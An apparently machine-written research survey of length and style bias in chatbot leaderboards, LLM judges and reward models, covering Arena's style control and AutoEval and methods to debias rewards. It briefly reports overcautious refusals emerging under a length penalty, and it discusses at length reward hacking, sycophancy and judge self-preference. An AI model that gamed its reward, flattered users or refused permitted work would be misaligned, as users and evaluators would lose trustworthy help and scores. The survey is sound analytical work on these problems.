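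Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted the judge's preferences with three terms:

log-odds that m beats b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and θ is their general strength. The difficulty of instruction x is d_x, and ψ describes how a model's performance changes with difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so beyond a certain point extra words hardly matter. The corrected win rate is the model's average chance of winning across all instructions when the length term is set to zero.

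They then tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: ordinary and length-controlled win rate | Standard: ordinary and length-controlled win rate | Detailed: ordinary and length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 41.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% | 64.3%, 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 23.0% | 18.3%, 23.7% | 24.6%, 23.2% |
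| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 18.2% | 15.7%, 25.3% | 24.4%, 30.3% |

GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate nearly tripled when it was asked for detailed rather than concise answers. The regression correction removed most of this gain for GPT-4 Turbo and all of the gain for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points. Claude 2.1 may have given better answers when asked for detail, or the regression may have removed only part of the bias.

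Models that write shorter answers rose. Claude 3 Opus's win rate increased from 29.0% to 40.4%. A preference-trained version of Mistral, whose answers were nearly twice as long, fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and lost eight places. The largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with their developers exploiting the benchmark's bias toward longer answers.

Arena's regression uses one length weight for all models, but φ_m differs from model to model, which lets developers cheat. A developer can cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only its best ones at full length. The short answers lose, but the regression with φ_m attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.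 Penalizing large values of φ_m reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

The main evidence for the correction was a closer match with Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). More importantly, Dubois and colleagues used Arena data from March 2024, five months before LMSYS introduced its own style correction, so the rankings they compared against still reflected voters' preference for longer answers.

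The better match therefore suggests that GPT-4 overvalued length *compared with Arena's voters*, but it can't show that the corrected score measures quality apart from length. If voters also overvalue length, a correction that left the same bias as theirs would match Arena better than one that removed all of it. Dubois and colleagues treat Arena only as a "silver standard" and accept that internet users may focus on surface features instead of harder-to-judge qualities such as factual accuracy.

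### When length is part of the quality

LMSYS describes length as a confounder, whereas Dubois and colleagues describe it as a mediator. A confounder influences both the thing under study and the outcome. If one model got easier prompts, prompt difficulty would confound its win rate. A mediator is a step through which one thing affects another. Length is mainly a mediator, because each model writes its own answers, so the choice of model affects their length, which in turn affects the vote.

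Holding a mediator such as length equal changes what the ranking estimates. The ordinary ranking estimates which model voters prefer, and the controlled one estimates which model they would prefer if the answers were equally long. Neither correctly credits a model for choosing a suitable length. The controlled ranking, for example, leaves out the useful skill of recognizing when a user wants a one-line answer.

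Confounding still makes the length coefficient hard to estimate. LMSYS calls its analysis "still observational" and gives the example of a reasoning question where one answer explains its steps. The explanation makes the answer both longer and better. If voters choose it because the steps are clear, the regression still attributes part of the win to length. Refusals can have a similar effect, since they are usually short and tend to lose for reasons other than length.

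The two-feature model, in which voters act on q + w·s, shows how far this can mislead a ranking. Suppose the leaderboard measures s perfectly and adds it to the regression. The coefficient it finds is approximately

γ = w + ρσ_q/σ_s

because a model's answers with more of the feature also tend to be better or worse. In the worked case w is 1, but the correlation ρ of −0.6 makes γ only 0.7. Training on votes had raised measured preference by 1.3 and the feature by 1.4. Style control subtracts 0.7 × 1.4, or 0.98, and leaves a gain of 0.32. The trained model still appears to be better, by about 56 Arena points, although its quality fell by 0.1.

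| Correlation between quality and the feature | Actual change in quality | Change without style control | Change with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.32 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +2.5 | +0.50 |
| +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +0.32 |

The correction is exact when quality and the feature are unrelated. In the other two cases it gives the same gain of 0.32, although one model got slightly worse and the other improved a great deal. In general, the controlled change is σ_q²(1 − ρ²)/β, where β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This can't be negative, so in this example style control would never show that training on votes had made a model worse.

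This happens because the controlled ranking compares answers with the same amount of the feature. If the feature is length, the trained model's answers are better by 0.32 at any given length. But the model now writes at lengths where its answers tend to be worse, which lowers their quality by 0.42, and the regression removes that loss along with the effect of voters' preference for length. These figures treat the regression as linear. In an actual logistic fit, random variation between answers would shrink the estimates but not change their direction.

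Style control is still useful in this example, because without it the first model would appear to have gained four times as much. A style-controlled score is a better guide than an ordinary one to how two models compare when they write at similar length, but it isn't a measure of quality free of voters' errors.

One could also object to removing style at all. Caoui treats every preference Arena's voters reveal as valuable to consumers, and estimates that the value the average user got from language models rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. More capable models account for 61% of that increase, and improvements in presentation, such as tone, readability and formatting, account for the rest. For practical guidance, presentation accounted for at least 44%. This approach suits a study of what people choose, but it counts a confident tone that hides an error as a benefit, because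 the user who votes for the answer doesn't know about the error.

### Evidence from experiments

A randomized experiment could settle how length and Markdown affect votes, which a regression on ordinary votes can't. In 2024, LMSYS said it was looking forward to running such experiments, but Arena's log of changes since July 2025 includes no results from any. The closest substitutes are smaller studies that deliberately altered answers, and their results don't fit the 2024 coefficients well.

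In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the version rewritten to be longer only about a third of the time, but chose the more structured version nearly 90% of the time. In LMSYS's regression, length had by far the largest effect and lists had little. Plausibly, the longer answers in ordinary votes usually contain more of what the user wanted, while much of the length added in the audit was unnecessary. If so, the length coefficient of 0.249 includes a good deal of legitimate preference for content, and style control lowers the scores of models that write long answers for good reasons too much. It may also correct too little for structure.

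The lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, by contrast, tended to choose longer answers even when length was no longer correlated with intended quality. Those answers could also differ in content, so the two experiments are compatible if people like length that adds material and dislike length that only adds words. Neither study is large or representative enough for its results to replace Arena's coefficients, and the audit relied on three raters per pair.

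Formatting would be easier to test than length. A leaderboard could show the same answer with its Markdown displayed to some randomly chosen users and as plain text to others. The words would be identical, so any difference in votes would be due to the formatting. Length can't be isolated this way, because changing an answer's length also changes what it says. An experiment can at best assign models at random to write more or less, as Dubois and colleagues did with their prompts, and have people check separately whether the longer answers are more useful.

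### Features that the regression leaves out

Style control corrects only for the features its designers chose to measure. Suppose voters respond to quality, length and expressed confidence, and the regression includes length but not confidence. If the three are unrelated, a developer can no longer raise a model's controlled score by making its answers longer, but can raise it as much as before by making them sound more confident.

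Arena's votes suggest this is a real possibility. Caoui found that voters strongly disliked tentative answers, and that OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive over time while Anthropic's changed little. Caoui doesn't link these changes to style control, and the companies may have made them for other reasons. But Arena isn't known to control for assertiveness, and in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters overlooked most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

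Adding a feature for assertiveness would raise the earlier difficulty in a worse form. Whether confidence is appropriate or harmful depends on whether the answer is correct, so a single coefficient would penalize some models for justified confidence. The regression would need data on which answers were correct, and votes don't provide it.

Voters' tastes also vary with the request. In Caoui's estimates, bold text, tables and lists added the most value to answers that gave information or practical guidance. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but usually hurt in practical guidance. A single weight for all prompts averages these tastes, so it overcorrects on some prompts and undercorrects on others. Fitting a separate regression for each kind of prompt reduces the problem but leaves fewer votes for each estimate.

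Style control adjusts the scores but not the votes. A reward model trained on Arena's votes can therefore learn the voters' full preference for length, even if the leaderboard later discounts it. Dubois and colleagues suggest applying their kind of correction during RLHF as well. Without such a step, a developer can train a model to write longer answers, and users will receive them even though the controlled ranking no longer rewards the length.

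## What changes when a model casts the votes

Style control takes the votes as given, but models now cast some of them, because a model can vote within minutes and human votes take days to collect. A developer can use an LLM judge, which has preferences from its own training. The developer can also train a reward model on earlier human votes, so that it learns the voters' preferences, and use its scores to pick the winner.

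### How LLM judges weigh style and correctness

Arena-Hard-Auto, or Arena-Hard for short, is one of the most popular benchmarks with an LLM judge. The judge writes its own answer to each question before comparing the tested model's answer with the baseline's. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the resulting 1,000 judgments into a score.

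In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the instructions so that the judge also compared the answers on five criteria. They didn't say how much each should count. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
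| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. The judge gave all its ratings together, so a good overall impression could have raised the rating for style. Human raters make the same kind of mistake, as when Hosking and colleagues' raters marked misplaced answers as less accurate. The tested models also ranged widely in ability, from OPT-125M, a tiny older model, to versions of GPT, which raises most of the correlations.

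A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues made one kind of change at a time to all of their highest-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

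The judge penalized extreme brevity almost five times as heavily as an important factual error. The changes weren't equally large, since an irritating tone affects every sentence and a false fact may affect only one. Compression could also have removed useful explanation, although the instructions required keeping every factual claim. But some of the wrong answers included the claim that a condition never held when it always did, and most users would want a judge to deduct more than 13% for that. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have been stricter.

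According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that changes in presentation reversed LLM judges' verdicts 28.6% of the time on average. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed GPT-4o's choice in 39.4% of cases. Some reversals may be reasonable, because a list can make an answer easier to use. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Google still warned in October 2026 that LLM judges can favor long answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and miss incorrect or unsafe content (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

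Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 20% of questions, their majority errs on about 10%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority still errs on 20%, and their agreement makes the verdict look more certain than it is. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) concluded that agreement among judges is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

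Style may sway an LLM judge less when the question is narrower. Since October 2026, Arena has used an LLM judge on its agent leaderboard to decide whether a command failed and what caused the error. The judge can still be wrong, but whether a command failed is a more definite question than which of two answers is better.

### Judge scores and measures of ability

Feuer and colleagues also compared how several leaderboards ranked eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, which grade answers against known solutions, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Their correlations with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, were 0.65 and 0.68. Their correlations with Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an LLM judge, were 0.51 and 0.40. The LLM judge therefore seemed to agree less with the known-answer tests than human voters did. But with only eight models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about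 −0.4 to 0.9, so the difference could easily be chance.

Their training experiments are more informative. They started with Llama 3 8B models, each fine-tuned on example answers from one of three datasets, and trained them further with DPO on UltraFeedback. They then tested the models on Arena-Hard-Auto and on 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety.

| First dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
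|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 | 4.3 to 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 | 18.0 to 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 | 9.2 to 13.8 |

Arena-Hard-Auto scores rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two, while world knowledge fell slightly in all three. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, and a version of GPT-4 was also the standard judge for Arena-Hard-Auto. The large gains on that benchmark are what one would expect if the models had learned GPT-4's preferences.

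The models may also have become better at things the other benchmarks didn't measure, such as explaining or organizing an answer. The Magpie model's safety score rose by five points, which is a real improvement. Feuer and colleagues write in their summary that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. That claim is stronger than their results support. A judge's score rose far more than the other measures, which sometimes fell. The results also come from small models, one LLM-judged benchmark and mostly one preference dataset.

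### When a judge compares its own answers

In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, for example, a judge with that excess would choose its own in 68%. Comparing judges with people is fairer than counting how often judges choose their own answers, because a good model should win often. But this comparison treats human votes as the standard, and some of the excess is justified if a judge notices mistakes that voters miss and its own answers contain fewer of them.

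In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified self-preference from bias. Eleven open-weight models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The researchers analyzed bias using only cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

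When the strongest judges voted for their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On mathematics, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers went to correct ones, as did 95.2% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's. On the other two tests, the figures were between 81% and 89%. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

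These percentages are weaker evidence of the judges' skill than they seem. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with an opponent's on 100 questions. Exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct, and the judge's is the correct one 95 times. A judge that always voted for itself, without reading either answer, would be right in 95% of its self-votes. The strong judges had this kind of advantage because most of their opponents were weaker models. This advantage also contributes to the study's finding that models that solve more problems are more accurate judges.

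The results look much worse when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of these cases on mathematics and 73% on general knowledge. Stronger models faced fewer such cases than weaker ones but made this mistake in a larger share of them. A benchmark that compares leading models would contain more of these cases, because a strong judge's opponents would more often be right when it was wrong.

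Some apparent self-preference may arise because judges can't solve the problem, rather than because they favor their own answers. A model that solves a problem incorrectly may find the same wrong answer convincing whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests this by comparing how often a judge wrongly votes for itself with how often it votes for another model's incorrect answer. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this correction, so about half could be explained by judges being unreliable on problems they can't solve.

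The rest seems to depend on the task and on how familiar the text is. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little self-preference when four models revised text to meet instructions that a program could check. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models better at recognizing their own writing also preferred it more strongly. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced the bias by replacing a few words with synonyms, but paraphrasing away all the stylistic clues could reverse this effect. Hiding who wrote an answer is therefore not a dependable remedy. Having the judge reason before its verdict looks more promising. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this substantially reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers, and models trained to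 reason at length cast the fewest such votes.

A judge can also favor answers from related models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated answers from their own model families as well as their own answers, even after accounting for human ratings of quality. If a model trained on another model's answers or choices comes to write like that teacher, using the teacher or a related model as the judge could inflate the trained model's score.

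### How AutoEval turns a reward model into a voter

Arena has automated some of its own voting with a reward model. Its AutoEval scores went live on 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). They give a new model a rating in under an hour, before enough people have voted on it. Arena first trains the reward model on millions of pairwise votes, then rates a new model in four steps:

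1. Arena samples real prompts from its live evaluation, along with the answers that users compared.
2. The new model answers each prompt, and its answer replaces one of the original two.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability.
4. Arena combines these automated votes with human votes on other models and calculates an Arena score for the new one.

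The third step uses a softmax, which for two answers is the same as the Bradley-Terry formula. It therefore splits each automated vote between the two models, for example 0.69 to 0.31, instead of giving the whole vote to one. Arena labels the resulting score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive.

Arena reports that its text reward model predicts human choices 8% to 10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The reward model has an advantage because it learned from votes on the same site. In 2024, LLM judges were about as accurate as the reward models then available. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) found that GPT-4o correctly predicted 67.7% of a sample of Arena votes, while the best reward model tested predicted 66.6%.

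A model can predict votes better without being a better judge of quality. Arena reports that LLM judges do poorly on hard prompts where neither answer is clearly better, while its reward model still captures what people prefer. In the two-feature model, these are the cases where the answers are nearly equal in quality, q, and the surface feature, w·s, has the most influence. The reward model's advantage could come from detecting subtle differences in usefulness, from learning the voters' taste in presentation, or from both.

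### What agreement with human votes can establish

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate every model released after that. The automated ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the live one, and most of the automated scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better one over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 points, and always when it was more than 15.

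A gap of 10 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.4%, so AutoEval can usually tell which of two models people will prefer, even when the preference is very slight. The test also used models that didn't exist when the training data ended, which rules out memorized results. This is strong evidence that AutoEval works for developers who want an early estimate of a model's Arena score.

A judge can achieve a high rank correlation despite many wrong votes, because the errors can cancel out over many prompts. In Frick and colleagues' data, GPT-4o got nearly a third of the individual votes wrong, yet its ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. The results for gaps of 10 and 15 points are more informative, because they show that AutoEval also orders closely matched models correctly.

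Arena calls the gap in these comparisons the "true performance gap", but it measures that gap with human votes, so the validation can't show whether AutoEval is free of voters' biases. In the worked case with two features, a reward model that had learned the voters' values exactly would show a gain on release day for the model whose quality had fallen. Human votes would then show the same gain, and the validation would count this as a success.

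Arena hasn't documented whether style control applies to the automated votes. It says that AutoEval follows the "exact same" ranking method as human votes but doesn't mention style control, and its leaderboard changelog has no entry for AutoEval. If the text leaderboard adjusts for length and Markdown by default, as seems likely, the same method would include that adjustment.

Even then, style control might correct the automated votes less well. The regression estimates one weight for length from all the votes, and most of those could be human. If the reward model favored length more than people do, that weight would be too small to remove the model's extra preference for length. Arena could check this by fitting the style weights separately to automated and human votes on the same pairs of answers.

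### What training against a similar reward model could do

A developer may not be able to obtain Arena's reward model, but can train a similar one on the votes that Arena has published or shared. The developer can then train a policy to score highly on that model. If the developer's model and AutoEval's reward model make the same mistakes, the policy's AutoEval score will rise with each shared mistake it exploits.

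Human votes would expose a model judge's mistakes that people don't share, and these can be large. One of the reward models that Zhu and colleagues studied would have overstated a small Google model's standing against GPT-4o mini by nearly 290 points if it had cast the votes. AutoEval may be much harder to mislead, but its published test doesn't show this. The dates suggest that the test models came out before AutoEval was public, in which case nobody had trained them specifically to do well on it.

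Replacing AutoEval scores with human votes limits the damage on the public leaderboard. It helps less if developers make decisions before the votes arrive. Arena suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a full live evaluation. A model that people would like but the reward model underrates might then never reach human voters.

Frick and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Chatbot Arena, tried to measure how the choice of reward model affects the language model trained with it. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, tests reward models on 16,038 Arena votes and on questions with known answers. To find out which test results predicted people's preferences among the trained models, they trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model, and let Arena's visitors compare them.

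Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of which came from Arena. For each prompt, each reward model selected the answer it ranked highest and a lower-ranked one. DPO then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, the trained models and three unaltered ones received 12,190 votes. The table compares the trained models' Arena scores with the original Llama's score of 1,178 and shows how often each reward model distinguished a correct answer from a wrong one.

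| Reward model used in training | Change in Arena score | Accuracy on known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | +38 | 69% |
| Athene-8B | +31 | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B | +26 | 60% |
| OffsetBias-8B | +22 | 64% |
| ArmoRM-8B | +11 | 61% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −2 | 61% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | −5 | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B | −5 | 63% |
| Nemotron-340B | −6 | 61% |

The best result corresponds to a 55% win rate over the original model. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, although all nine were popular or had done well on RewardBench. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce less popular language models. The reward model with 340 billion parameters came last despite its size.

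A reward model's accuracy on individual Arena votes was the best predictor of the trained model's Arena score, with a correlation of 0.77. How well the reward model ranked existing language models had almost no correlation with that score. This is a reason not to treat AutoEval's rank correlation of 0.98 as evidence that its reward model would be safe or useful to train on. A ranking averages over many answers, while training compares individual answers and can exploit a weakness in any one area. Consistent with this, a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the Arena score better than its average did.

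Accuracy on known answers predicted Arena scores less well than accuracy on votes did. Frick and colleagues attribute this to preference and correctness not always matching. When they used style-controlled Arena scores instead, the correlations with accuracy on votes fell, while those with accuracy on known answers stayed the same. One explanation is that a reward model that predicts votes well has partly learned voters' style preferences and passes them on to the policy. But the drop was small, and the comparison included only nine models.

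That small number also limits the main finding. A correlation of 0.77 across nine models has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures before singling out the best. They used DPO on answers that the original model had already written, so the policy couldn't search for new ways to exploit the reward. When they instead had reward models choose among up to 32 answers to programming problems, many chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

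Later research has not settled the question. Wen, Lou and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that it remains unclear how well a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons reflects the performance of a policy trained on it. *RewardEval*, which uses new human prompts, reports that its accuracy scores correlate highly with results from both best-of-N selection and RLHF.

Preference Proxy Evaluations measured success by Arena scores, so it can identify reward models that make a policy more popular but not those that make it better in ways voters miss. To separate popularity from quality, researchers could train a policy on a reward model like AutoEval's and measure the policy's automated score, its score from human votes and its accuracy on questions with known answers. An automated score well above the human one would reveal mistakes specific to the reward model. If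 both scores rose while accuracy fell, that would suggest a blind spot that the reward model and the voters share.

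## Whether biases can be removed from the reward

Style control corrects a leaderboard but not the policy, so a developer who wants to keep a bias out of the policy has to change the training. The main methods change the comparisons, the reward model, the objective or the form of the reward. Most reduce the bias they target, but it is much harder to show that the trained policy is better as a result and hasn't picked up a different bias.

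### Changing the comparisons

Counterfactual augmentation adds comparisons in which the answer with an unwanted feature, such as jargon, loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected pairs from the Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They paired this rewritten answer with the original winner, which they kept as the preferred answer. They also mixed in comparisons from Arena, to keep the data from drifting too far from ordinary answers, and retrained the reward models.

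Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average across the five audited features. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed.

The increases are a predictable side effect of the method. The answer with the feature loses every new comparison, so the reward model learns to score the feature lower on every kind of question. That works for jargon, which people disliked, but not for structured answers, which people liked about as much as the reward models did.

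A cruder repair balances the data so that long and short answers win equally often. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Singhal and colleagues did this with the WebGPT comparisons, the correlation between reward and length went from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model had little besides length to predict human choices with, so its agreement with them fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

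### Editing the reward model

A reward model ends in a small layer, called the head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN, a method from 2024, uses two heads. Training makes the length head's score follow the answer's length and keeps the quality head's score independent of it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head.

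In ODIN's original tests, as Lamparth and colleagues describe them, the quality head's correlation with length fell almost to zero, and policies trained on it scored higher than ordinary ones at the same answer length. ODIN did less well in a later re-test by Bu and colleagues, where its policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%. But its answers were about a fifth shorter, so the near-draw could still be an improvement if the judge favored longer answers. Bu and colleagues' own version keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it on each prompt. It won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, which suggests that some prompts call for longer answers.

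Fein and colleagues edit a finished reward model without retraining it. For length, they collected its internal representations of padded correct solutions to math problems and of concise correct solutions to the same problems. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, p, that stands for length. They then remove that direction from the representation h of every new answer before the head scores it:

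h′ = h − α(p · h)p

p is a unit vector, and α sets how much to remove, with 1 meaning all of it. In the older DeBERTa reward model, the correlation between reward and response length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Accuracy on that benchmark, averaged over five reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each math problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa.

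The reward models generally penalized hedging. After the same method removed the hedging direction, every model scored the plain version higher on questions where it ranked the correct answer first, and the hedged version higher where it didn't. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which the general penalty had hidden.

The best amount to remove, α, depends on the reward model. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the confidence label it favored and the correctness of the answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then dropped to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to choose α. The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or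 causing other harm. They conclude that the reward models represent agreement and useful information along the same direction.

BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, chooses its edits separately for each dataset. It first uses deliberate rewrites and natural differences between answers to train an encoder whose outputs each represent one attribute, such as length, confidence or sycophancy. For each attribute, it then finds the direction and size of an edit to the head. Given a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the rewards there and applies the highest-ranked edits, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

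Average accuracy on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models. On Arena-StyleConflict, where the shorter answer always counts as correct, it rose by 18.0 points. Liu and colleagues also used one edited reward model to select answers and to train two small policies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting answers and found less padding and sycophancy, with about the same quality.

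BiasReducer makes each edit as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a fixed amount. This limit preserves the reward model's useful knowledge, but also any bias the raters share. In the worked case with two features, a reward that measured quality perfectly would predict votes much less accurately than one that had copied the raters' bias, so the limit would stop the edit long before it reached the better reward.

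### Penalizing length in the objective

A length penalty leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a charge for every token:

reward used in training = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

With a length penalty of λ = 4, an answer that is 100 tokens longer needs a reward model score 4 points higher to offset the penalty. R-DPO, the equivalent for DPO, puts the penalty in the loss.

Length penalties reliably shorten answers, but their effect on quality is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues point to R-DPO's own results on summarizing Reddit posts, where at one setting of β the penalty lowered the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries from about 56% to about 45%. R-DPO's developers called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues calculate that it was significant. In another test they cite, Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty during PPO to three models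 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the models had started giving overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not measure whether models trained without the penalty refused less.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

A developer can also replace the single learned score with a list of written criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to derive 329 criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave. The criteria include overstating certainty and giving excessively harsh feedback. An LLM grader scores each answer on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

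The model about to be trained first ranks sets of candidate answers, using the constitution as a guide. A regression then finds the initial weights that best reproduce those rankings. The developer can read these weights, change them, or restrict their signs so that an undesirable behavior can never raise the reward. Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 criteria in their experiments, mostly because the others rarely varied. For training, they kept the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and had the model imitate it.

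An answer that agrees with the user isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the model might have given the same answer without knowing the user's opinion. To grade sycophancy, the grader also receives new answers to the prompt with the user's opinion removed, and it scores whether the substance changed.

The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When Gaebler and colleagues penalized it, three models with 12 to 20 billion parameters became substantially less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training. In another experiment with gender-biased preference labels, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while rubric-based rewards passed on much less of it. Some behaviors could not be adjusted separately, since a higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful.

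A sign constraint can remove a preference that every rater shares, which a repair judged by agreement with raters can't do. In the two-feature model, where raters act on q + w·s, the developer can keep the weight on s at or below zero, regardless of the votes. This requires the developer to know that s is a problem and the grader to recognize s in an answer. If criteria are correlated, the preference could still affect the reward. For example, if flattering answers also score well for warmth, a regression that can't reward flattery could put more weight on warmth instead.

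Graders can be exploited too. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on rubric scores from a weak LLM grader. During training, a panel of stronger judges rejected a growing share of the criteria that the grader newly credited, rising from 39% to 65%.

### What else changes when length is no longer rewarded

Removing one feature from the reward usually changes others. In the Gaussian model of training, suppose the reward gives length a weight w_L. Removing that weight changes the average of any other property g in the trained policy's answers by

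change in g = −w_L · Cov(length, g)/β

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. Hedges take up words, so confident answers may tend to be shorter. The covariance between length and confidence is then negative, and removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. If longer answers also tend to be better, the same repair lowers quality. In the variant of the worked case with a correlation of +0.6, removing the feature from the reward cuts the gain in quality from 1.1 to 0.5.

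Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and describe it as optimization pressure moving from one feature to another. In the formula, however, the reward for confidence doesn't grow. The reward for length had been keeping confidence down, and the repair removes that restraint.

Sycophancy may be linked to length in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other users. Answers that endorsed the writer's behavior were on average 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post.

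### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues then tested for substitution in actual training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They did twelve runs, with four random seeds at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8.

Afterward, the policies answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA, and stated how likely each trivia answer was to be correct. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than guessing at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

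| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
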